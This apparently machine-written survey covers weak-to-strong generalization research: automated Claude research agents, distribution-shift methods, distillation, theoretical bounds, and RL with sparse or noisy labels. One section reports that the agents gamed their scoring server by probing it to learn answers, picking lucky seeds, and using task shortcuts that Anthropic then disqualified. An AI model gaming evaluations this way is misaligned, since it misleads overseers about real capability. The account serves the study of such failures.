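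The extreme test overstates the problem somewhat, since human labellers don't write their answers into the question, but it shows that a good student model is not enough. A model that predicts its labellers well and is rewarded for matching them should be expected to end up with a PGR near zero, unless the training method deliberately gives some weight to the model's own answers.

### Claude agents look for better methods

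By 2026, AI agents were doing this research themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic. Two of the researchers, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the 2023 study.

A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, similar to the reward modelling task on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

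Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum, and a separate server scored their predictions. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The total cost was about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

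Each agent had received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study. A fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing also made them worse, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested their ideas on a small scale.

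One successful method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak supervisor as a noisy channel whose error rate differs from question to question.

1. The untrained student compares each pair of answers several times, for example with three wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. Its average preference serves as a first estimate of which answer is better.
2. For each pair, the method records how confident the weak supervisor was, how strong and how stable the student's preference was, and whether the two agreed.
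3. From these records it estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of pair. It has no correct labels for this. It chooses the error rates that best explain the labels the supervisor gave, taking the student's preferences as a starting point.
4. Bayes' rule combines the student's preference with the weak label to give a new label.
5. The student trains on the new labels. Its improved predictions then replace the old preferences, and the method estimates the error rates and labels again, twice in all.

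To illustrate the fourth step with made-up numbers, suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the chance that A is better is (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 73%, so the new label still favours A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 31% and the new label favours B. The new labels can therefore follow the supervisor where it is reliable, and mostly follow the student elsewhere.

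Other methods used more unusual signals. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activations for a pattern that gave consistent answers when the two responses swapped places. It gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the weak label. Wen and colleagues say they had expected many of the successful methods to fail.

### Correct labels behind the score

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time the server returned a PGR computed from those labels. Strong supervision therefore guided the search, even though the student trained only on weak labels.

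On a test of 1,000 yes/no questions, anyone who changes one prediction at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls can learn every answer in about 1,000 submissions. The agents discovered this method and used it on the five examples they were least sure of. They also trained many versions of a model with different random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours.

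On other tasks, the agents found ways to avoid using either model. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but its researchers had not predicted them.

The fairest test of the methods is therefore their performance on data that played no part in the search. The researchers applied two of them to mathematics and programming, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct, and allowed changes only to the methods' settings. The method that had scored 0.97 reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still twice the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse in programming, because it relied on the student's answers before training, which were much poorer there.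 The mathematics results are hard to explain as overfitting to the original score, but all these tests used the same small model as the student.

Anthropic also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its real training system and its own data on which answers people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used the noisy-channel method, which had a PGR of 0.78. They attribute the result to the method's first step, where Sonnet's untrained preferences between answers were too weak to correct the weak labels, perhaps because the researchers asked only for a one-word choice and didn't let the model reason first. The trial doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would work on a large model.

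A superhuman task has no correct labels from which to compute a PGR, so agents would have to search for methods on tasks with known answers and rely on those methods transferring. Wen and colleagues hope that a sufficiently general method would transfer to tasks that are harder to score, such as judging research plans. The results in programming and on Sonnet 4 suggest that transfer is currently the weakest part of this approach.

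Transfer worked better in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train models out of ten faults, including deception and flattery of users. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, while 28 human safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, which could test and revise their ideas while the people submitted one proposal each. The study again measured success with tests written in advance.

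### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the 2023 experiments, the weak supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. But people who supervise a very capable model may have to judge things that are difficult and new to them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a radiologist who is used to one kind of scanner and misreads images from another.

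They first repeated the experiment with AlexNet and DINO, but had AlexNet label photographs corrupted in 19 ways that it had not seen in training. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than AlexNet. They then used datasets in which the data change for more natural reasons. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

| Images | Weak supervisor | Student, plain fine-tuning | Student, RAVEN | Strong ceiling |
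|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no change | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, new time period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

Plain fine-tuning recovered about 60% of the gap on ordinary photographs but an average of only 2% on the other three datasets. This time the student had plenty of unused ability, since correct labels would have taken it above 90% on two of the datasets, but the weak labels were too poor to elicit it.

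Their own method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, because those labels are more likely to be right. Training then alternates between updating the student and shifting weight towards the supervisors whose labels best fit the student's predictions. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, although the student had no ground-truth labels. With three supervisors, RAVEN raised the average PGR on the three changed datasets from 0.02 to 0.16.

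RAVEN did better with text. In one test, supervisors trained on people's judgements of which chatbot answer was more helpful had to judge which was less harmful. Plain fine-tuning recovered 0.22 of the gap and RAVEN 0.59. Some of RAVEN's most impressive figures involve very small gaps. On customer reviews, for example, it recovered 0.86 of the gap by raising accuracy from 66.3% to 70.2%, with a ceiling of 70.8%.

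RAVEN depends on the supervisors making different mistakes, but in most of the tests they differed only in the random seed used to train them. Jeon and colleagues say it is unclear whether this captures the variety of human annotators. If every available expert misreads a new kind of scan in the same way, the first stage of training will treat the misread scans as easy examples.

### Reusing what a small model learned

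Two methods from 2026 let a weak model teach a stronger one without the student copying the teacher's answers. Both start from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and training moves its probability for each next word towards the teacher's. This works well if the teacher is better than the student, but a weaker teacher can make the student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a student with 7 billion parameters scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME. Distillation from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 51.3%, lowered the student's score to about 50%.

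The teacher had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. To pass on only the changes from this training, Feng and colleagues compare the teacher before and after it, and reward the student for choosing words that became more likely in the teacher.

Suppose a solution can continue in two ways, and the student gives the first a probability of 60%. Reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for it from 20% to 40%, and so lowered the other from 80% to 60%. Ordinary distillation would pull the student down towards 40%. The new method multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the teacher's relative change, which gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the first continuation and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for the second. After rescaling, the student's probability for the first rises to 80%. (This is the idealised result with a standard penalty for moving away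 from the starting model.)

The student with 7 billion parameters rose to 63.1%, and a Qwen model with 4 billion rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, though both had started out better than the teacher. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 48.3% to 58.3% after about four hours on eight graphics processors, not counting the teacher's own training. In a timed comparison, reinforcement learning took 160 hours on 32 processors for a small teacher and 320 hours for the larger model, so using the small teacher saved about half the time.

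*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) also uses the answer-checking program to train the student. The student makes its own attempts, and the checked results determine how its probabilities should move. The method splits that movement into a part along the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the teacher and a part at right angles to it. It makes the first part 50% larger, even when that part points against the teacher's change. The teacher can therefore speed up the student's learning but cannot set its goal, because the student doesn't move if its own results imply no change.

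They tested it with a teacher of 4 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion on four sets of competition mathematics.

| Model or method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 39.4 |
| On-policy distillation alone | 39.4 |
| Both combined | 44.0 |
| Reverse distillation | 51.9 |

The trained students' scores are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how fast a student learned as well as its final score. Across several tasks, students reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than under reinforcement learning alone. On a set of logic puzzles, a teacher that solved only 29% helped train a student that solved about 88%.

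Park and colleagues also tested Feng and colleagues' method, and it did worse than reinforcement learning alone, averaging 37.8% against 45.4% across one mathematics test and two kinds of puzzle. Feng and colleagues had found that it did better than reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The settings might explain part of the difference, because Park and colleagues used the published ones, and Feng and colleagues say that the best settings depend on the pair of models.

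In both studies, the teacher learned from programs that check answers, so the feedback it received was correct even though its abilities were limited. The results show that a stronger model can benefit from a weaker model's training without inheriting its limits. They provide little evidence about tasks in which the weak supervisor's own judgement is the only signal. Like R1-Zero's training, reverse distillation gives the student no direction on a problem if all of its attempts fail, and the teacher's help then has no signal to amplify.

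## Mathematical limits on how far a student can surpass its supervisor

A student can surpass its supervisor only by disagreeing with some of the supervisor's labels. But it may disagree because its answer is right or because it learned badly, and a developer without the correct answers can't tell which. Since 2024, researchers have proved, for several kinds of model, when disagreement is an improvement and how large the improvement can be. Unlike the information bound, which limits every possible learner, these theorems cover only particular students trained in particular ways, all of them much simpler than a language model.

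### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat a model as a function that turns an input x into a number. The distance between two models f and g is the average squared difference between their outputs:

d(f, g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs x

A model's error is its distance from the correct function. The *misfit* is the distance between the trained student and its supervisor. The theorem is

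student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.20, and the student still differs from the supervisor by 0.05 after training on its labels. The student's error is then at most 0.15. If training on correct labels would have reduced the student's error to 0, its PGR, measured in errors, is at least 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

The proof treats each model as a point, with the supervisor at W, the correct function at C and the student at S. Training picks S because it is the nearest point to W among all the functions the student can learn. If the angle at S between the lines to W and C were less than 90°, a small step from S towards C would bring the student closer to W, which is impossible. So the angle is at least 90°, and the square of the side WC is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. The two are equal when the angle is exactly 90°, by Pythagoras's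 theorem. The squared lengths are the distances d, so the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

The argument needs four conditions.

1. Training minimises the squared difference from the labels.
2. The set of functions the student can learn is *convex*, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in it. Otherwise the small step from S towards C might land on a function the student can't learn.
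3. The correct function is in the set.
4. The student finds the best fit over all inputs, which takes unlimited labels.

The supervisor can be any function. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gains matched the misfit almost exactly.

A language model meets the convexity condition if developers freeze its pretrained layers and train only a final linear layer, which is a common way to adapt a model. Fine-tuning all the weights violates the condition. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also drops the convexity requirement for a student that blends k strong models, but the guarantee then includes an extra error that vanishes only as k grows.

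Limited labels and an imperfect student also weaken the guarantee. Charikar and colleagues prove a version for that case that adds correction terms to the student's error. One term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so 10,000 times as many labels make it only ten times smaller. Another grows with the square root of the student's smallest possible error. If that error is 0.01, the term is on the order of 0.1, which would exceed the gain of 0.05 in the example.

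A developer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, even on a task that nobody can do. But the misfit guarantees a gain only if the student can express the correct function, and nobody can check that on such a task. In an example from *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a supervisor's labels contain a component that the student cannot express, so the student drops it, and the misfit is 1. The student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's if the component was a mistake and 1 higher if it was correct, but the labels, the student and the misfit are identical in both cases.

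### A student that stops early

A big student can usually copy a small supervisor exactly, so the best fit has a misfit of 0 and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement over the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a student can still do better than its supervisor if training stops before it copies the supervisor exactly.

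The teacher and student are both two-layer networks. The first layer computes random features of the input and stays fixed, while training adjusts only the weights the second layer uses to add those features up. The teacher has few features and the student has very many. The teacher is trained on unlimited correct labels, so its errors come only from its small size. The student's trainable weights start at zero, and it is trained only on the teacher's labels. It has no pretraining and no information that the teacher lacks.

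The gain comes from the student learning some components of the teacher's function faster than others. After training for time t, it has copied a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each component, where ψ measures how strongly the student's features express that component, so it copies strongly expressed components faster.

A teacher might output 0.9 times the correct function plus a stray part with a mean square of 0.09. Errors are scaled so that always answering 0 gives an error of 1, which makes this teacher's error (1 − 0.9)² + 0.09 = 0.1. In this example, the correct function is a strong component, with ψ = 1, and the stray part consists of weak components, with ψ = 0.01.

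| Training time | Share of the correct part copied | Share of the stray part copied | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.19 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 7% | 0.011 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

At time 7 the student's error is about a tenth of the teacher's. By time 500 the student has copied almost everything, and its error is nearly back to 0.1.

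The example assumes that the stray part is weak. Medvedev and colleagues proved that if the teacher is large enough and the correct function lies in components that the student learns quickly, most of the teacher's error lies in components that the student learns slowly. In one family of networks, the student's error is then at most about the square of the teacher's. In a family that uses the common ReLU activation function, it is at most about the teacher's error to the power 1.49, under a statistical assumption that other researchers have tested widely. In the paper's ReLU simulations, a student with 16,384 features outperformed teachers with 16 to 256.

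### The quadratic limit

Squaring the error is also the best such a student can do. If the teacher's error is L, Medvedev and colleagues prove that

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L².

A slightly weaker limit holds for a chain of students, each of which trains the next. Let a function's size be its root mean square, with the correct function having size 1. The teacher has fitted the correct function as well as it can, so it cannot improve by scaling its answers down, which means the square of its size is at most 1 − L. A student that starts from zero and fits the teacher cannot end up larger than the teacher, and neither can any later student in the chain. With L = 0.1, they all have a size of at most √0.9, or about 0.949. Each is therefore at least 0.051 away from the correct function, so its error is at least 0.051², or about 0.0026.

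| Teacher's error | Lowest possible error of a student | Lowest possible error after a chain of students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

A good teacher can produce an excellent student. For example, if the correct answers average zero, a teacher with an error of 0.1 accounts for 90% of their variation, and its student could account for about 99%. A teacher that is barely better than always answering 0 can produce only a poor student, however large the student is. Bootstrapping through ever larger models, as Burns and colleagues did with chess puzzles, would not remove this limit if each model started from zero.

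The limit holds for any fixed features, not just random ones, including those from pretraining, and for many training methods. It would apply to a language model if developers froze the network, attached a new output layer that started at zero, and trained that layer on weak labels with a squared loss. It does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights. A student that already knows the answer can be better than its teacher by any margin. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a Chinese speaker being taught to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names by a teacher who speaks no Chinese.

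The limit should also be read with caution because it concerns squared error, while many tasks only need the right choice. Suppose the correct answer is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and a student always outputs +0.2 or −0.2 with the correct sign. Its squared error is a high 0.64, but it gets every question right. Random label errors can produce this result. If labels are right 60% of the time, their average is a fifth of the correct answer, so a student that learns the average makes no mistakes. The quadratic limit therefore does not contradict Angluin and Laird's customs official, who can become far more accurate than the inspectors.

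### Training too long, or on too many labels

Some students do reach the limit, as Oliveira and Paquette showed in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026). They used the same kind of networks, with an infinitely wide student and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If the correct function is a single spherical harmonic (the equivalent on a sphere of a pure tone) and the teacher is large enough to learn it, a student whose training stops at the right time has an error proportional to the square of the teacher's. For ReLU networks, the proof relies on treating the random features as if they followed a normal distribution. Simulations in up to 28 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas.

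They also worked out how the student's error depends on when training stops. The error from what the student has not yet learned falls during training, while the error it picks up from quirks of the teacher's particular features rises. A student that stops too early has learned too little. One that stops somewhat too late still improves on its teacher, but its error is larger than the square of the teacher's. If it trains until it has learned everything the teacher can express, its error is of the same order as the teacher's.

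The student has more difficulty when the correct function is made of several tones, because it learns each one at a different time. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, a loud tone and a faint one together give the teacher an error of about 1/d³, where d is the number of input dimensions. Squaring that error would give 1/d⁶, but the best possible student reaches only about 1/d⁵, because by the time it has learned the faint tone it has also copied some of the teacher's mistakes about the loud one. In another example, the faint tone is too complex for the teacher to learn, and no choice of when to stop training improves the student by more than a constant factor. A student trained from zero cannot recover a tone that is entirely missing from its teacher's output, though it can reduce the errors in tones the teacher expresses badly.

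These formulas assume fixed features, but a language model's features change during fine-tuning. Even so, the best time to stop training probably still depends on how complex the correct function is and how it divides into parts, which a developer without correct labels doesn't know. This may be why Burns and colleagues got only part of the possible gain when they used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop.

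Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) studies a teacher and a student that are linear models of the same size, trained to the end by the same rule. Given as many of the teacher's labels as it has parameters, the student can recover the teacher exactly and gains nothing. Given fewer, it finds the smallest solution that fits them, which leaves out part of the teacher's function. This helps if the missing part contains more of the teacher's noise than of the truth. The paper calculates the range of label counts in which the student outperforms the teacher. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with too many it learns the teacher's noise. For some kinds of data, there are two separate ranges in which the student does better.

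In a second setting, the student had more random features than the teacher. The scarcer of labels and features determined how much of the teacher's error the student filtered out, and adding more of the other only helped.

More labels always help when errors are random, because the errors average out. Here the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, so more labels only give a more precise picture of its mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than its teacher. That study found no formula for the turning point. To use the theory, a developer would need to know how a language model's features vary and how noisy the supervisor is, and would have to assume that fine-tuning behaves like linear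 regression.

### Starting near the answer

Medvedev and colleagues studied student networks that start with no prior knowledge. Yao and colleagues asked how much the knowledge a student gains from pretraining matters. In their model, the answer to a question depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. The student is trained to find that direction, and the angle between its current direction and the right one measures its progress.

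In a space with a million dimensions, a random starting direction is almost exactly at right angles to the correct one. If the task has no simple linear or quadratic trend to follow, a student starting there learns nothing useful from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, even if every label is correct. Pretraining helps by starting the student closer to the correct direction. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the direction in which the unlabelled data vary most, which works if that direction is relevant to the task.

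When the student is close to the correct direction, the slope of the training loss moves it closer despite the supervisor's bias. The proof guarantees this only within 0.6° to 6.1° of the correct direction, depending on which of three example functions is used. In simulations, it happened up to about 50° away.

Once inside, the student improves until it reaches a level that the supervisor's bias helps to set. The guaranteed limit on the squared distance from the answer approaches

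7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²,

where φ is the largest amount by which the weak labels distort the direction of training, μ measures how steeply the error rises away from the answer, δ is the step size and G is a constant that reflects the randomness of individual examples. Smaller steps reduce the first term but not the second. Halving the supervisor's bias divides the second term by four. Since the formula is an upper limit on the error, it doesn't prove that the student can't get closer. The simulations did show a plateau. After it, with a long enough training run, the student slowly slid back towards the supervisor's level.

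Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real language models. Their students were 154 published snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken throughout pretraining. Supervisors with about one billion parameters labelled which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or less harmful, and the researchers used these labels to train a small output layer on each frozen snapshot. The earliest snapshots, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. Later ones did, and their accuracy rose, then levelled off and fluctuated.

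This is good evidence that the effect appears during pretraining and is not a property of a model's size. The plateau is weaker evidence for the theory, because a model's features for judging chatbot answers may stop improving late in pretraining whatever the labels. Accuracy after weak training also closely followed how easily a simple classifier could read the relevant concept from the frozen snapshot. In one Pythia test, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in accuracy between snapshots. What the snapshot already contained seems to account for most of the result.

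Medvedev and colleagues get a gain without pretraining, which is compatible with Yao and colleagues' result because the tasks differ. In Medvedev and colleagues' task, the correct function lies in the strong components that a large student learns first, so the student loses little by starting from zero. Yao and colleagues chose functions without such components to guide the student, because they think complex reasoning is more like this. They accept the other result and argue only that pretraining makes the gain reliable in language models. They also note that the misfit theorem relies on pretraining in practice, since a student without good features is unlikely to be able to express the correct function.

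Pretraining can therefore lift the quadratic limit, but only if it has already brought the model near the answer. The proof assumes this by requiring that the main pattern in the pretraining data point roughly towards the answer. The assumption is plausible for a skill that many people have written about, but whether it holds for a skill that no human has is still in question.

### Rewriting the labels

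In another approach, called *label refinement*, the student rewrites the supervisor's labels before training on them. The student, which is the stronger model, sees some of the weak supervisor's answers as examples, uses them to write its own answers, and then trains on those. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, August 2025) examines whether this method reaches the correct answer with unlimited data.

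In one analysis, a language model is a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas or ways of solving a problem. The pretrained model has learned every concept correctly but uses them in the wrong proportions. The weak supervisor uses the right proportions but carries out each concept badly. The ideal student would use the supervisor's proportions and carry out each concept as well as the pretrained model can.

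Plain training on weak labels fails because it also teaches the student the supervisor's poor execution. Mixing in the student's original data doesn't help, since those data have the wrong proportions. More data of either kind can't remove the remaining error.

Refinement does better but also falls short. The strong model has to infer from the examples which concept the supervisor has in mind, and it always leaves some probability on the wrong ones. The theorem shows only that refinement is imperfect, and the error may be tiny. If two concepts start out equally likely and each example is twice as likely under the right one, ten examples reduce the chance of the wrong one to 1 in 1,025. The error is more serious if the supervisor applies one concept so badly that its answers look like those for another.

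Somerstep and colleagues also describe a method that does reach the truth in their theoretical model. It separates the strong model's and the weak supervisor's answers into concepts, matches the two sets, and combines the supervisor's proportions of each concept with the strong model's execution. They tested a simple version by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona, using weak labels from four models, most of which had around 7 billion parameters. This version sorted the strong model's answers into clusters and trained on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. Plain training on the weak labels made the model less accurate, and refinement preserved its accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely. The new method preserved accuracy and transferred the persona.

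Personas are easy to tell apart, but to use the method on mathematical reasoning, a developer would have to split a model's behaviour into distinct concepts and recognise each one in the work of a much weaker model. Somerstep and colleagues say that this may not be practical. In their test on school mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned nothing from the weak models' solutions. Refinement gave better results, but not as good as training on data from a capable model. Even the ideal method only changes how often the strong model uses concepts it already has, so it cannot add a skill missing from the mixture.

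### What the student inherits

If students filter out some kinds of mistake and copy others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value*, from November 2026, makes this exact for linear students, such as a new output layer trained on frozen features. The supervisor's error splits into a part the student can express and a part it cannot, and in the simplest case

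student's error = smallest error possible for this student + the part of the supervisor's error it can express.

In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can express the supervisors' largest mistakes.

Weighting several supervisors by accuracy can therefore go badly wrong. Suppose one makes large mistakes that the student can't learn and another makes small ones that it learns easily. The first is the better teacher, but it would get almost no weight. In a simulated group of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors were unstructured. No one has yet measured how large the mismatch is for real experts or language models.

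Finding the better teacher takes some correct labels, but perhaps not many. With m supervisors, the choice depends on at most m − 1 unknown numbers, however many features the student has. The expected loss from choosing imperfectly is at most v(m − 1)/n, where n is the number of correct labels and v is an upper limit on their average squared value, including noise. For ten supervisors, 900 correct labels would limit this loss to a hundredth of v. Reliably predicting whether a student will beat its supervisor is a separate problem. In simulations with unrelated supervisors, it took about 175 correct labels for two supervisors and about 750 for 256 supervisors.

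This relies on the fact that training a linear student on a blend of two supervisors' labels gives the same result as training a separate student on each supervisor's labels and blending the students' outputs. Fine-tuning all of a language model's weights has this property only approximately, and only when the weights change very little.

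## Training with few, noisy or easy labels

If pretraining has already brought a model close to the answer, training labels can add little. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes this easy to test, because researchers who have all the correct answers can withhold most of them, replace them with wrong ones or ignore them. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly on small, openly available models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

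### Eight problems

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. The problems came from mathematics, science and two algorithmic puzzles, called graph tasks, that are rare in pretraining text. Each model first attempted every problem 16 times, and the researchers kept only those it could already solve some of the time, meaning at least once but not every time. With a set of eight, each problem came up eight times per training step, and the model attempted it eight times on each occasion. Over the 496 steps, the researchers therefore used each stored answer to grade about 32,000 attempts.

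The table shows how much each model had improved by the time its training reward levelled off (first reached 99% of its highest value). Gains are in percentage points on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems.

| Source of the eight problems | Model | Step at which reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |
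| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 |
| Science | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 7.3 |
| Graph tasks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 21.0 |
| Graph tasks | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 9.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved almost as much on mathematics tests after training on eight science problems as on eight mathematics problems. Eight answers about physics, chemistry and biology can't teach a model competition mathematics, so the training must have elicited an ability it already had. When the reward of the eight-problem run levelled off, the same model trained on 2,048 mathematics problems scored about a point lower on the tests than the eight-problem run. Llama, however, needed at least 512 problems for meaningful gains.

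Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and Llama on 9 trillion, and the Qwen-Math models were trained on another trillion tokens of mathematical text. They also looked for the behaviour that made Llama's reward level off so early. Llama produced a greater variety of solutions than Qwen, contrary to what they had expected, but it lacked *faithful* reasoning, meaning steps that logically support the final answer, as judged by another language model. Many of Llama's correct answers in mathematics did not follow from the steps before them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers to the training problems.

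The point at which the reward levels off does not perfectly predict how much a model improves. The reward for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B levelled off at step 170, well before that of the math version, but the general-purpose model gained more on MATH-500 (the paper gives its gain as both 32.1 and 42.6 points).

A controlled experiment supports the explanation better than the comparison between families does. Rahman and colleagues took the base version of Llama3.2-3B and gave one copy further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned both copies on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning or only the finished solution. They then ran reinforcement learning in three separate settings, with eight problems, with 70% wrong labels, and with the model's own majority vote as the label. Fine-tuning on full reasoning made the model's reasoning more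 faithful and, by itself, brought modest gains with eight problems and with the majority vote. Adding the extra pretraining gave the largest gains in all three settings. Extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on finished solutions failed in two of the three.

The model could learn from eight labels at the end of training because it had already learned from 43,500 checked solutions. People could not write such solutions for a task they cannot do.

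### Wrong labels

Rahman and colleagues trained models on 2,048 problems, replacing some of the correct answers with the wrong answer the model had given most often in 96 attempts. Results changed little when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, but Llama in mathematics and science, and Qwen on the graph tasks, did worse once half the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics hardly changed however many labels were wrong, so it was learning the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

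Angluin and Laird's customs official would fail completely if inspectors were wrong 70% of the time. Qwen probably tolerates that much noise because it isn't learning mathematics from the labels. An attempt with a wrong answer may still set out the problem properly and work through it step by step, and rewarding it strengthens those habits too.

The result does not show that experts can be careless. The wrong answers in this experiment had little in common across problems, so the model could not learn a general rule from them. Rahman and colleagues did not test mistakes that follow a rule, and the student models trained by Burns and colleagues readily copied such mistakes.

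### One example and random rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with 1,209 problems. Nearly every problem they tried on its own raised the score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were two problems that the model hardly ever solved.

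One of these problems is to find how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the label was 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6%. Training still worked even though the label counted the model's usual, more accurate answer as wrong.

The model learned to give the expected answer within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Late in training, its reasoning on the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, while its reasoning on test problems remained normal. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model learning the expected answer format. Format can't explain all of the gain, because training on single mathematics problems also improved the model's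 answers to school science questions. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem improved models in subjects far from mathematics, in some cases by more than training on thousands of examples did.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed all information from the reward in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five kinds of reward.

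| Which attempts earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that match a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of them, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

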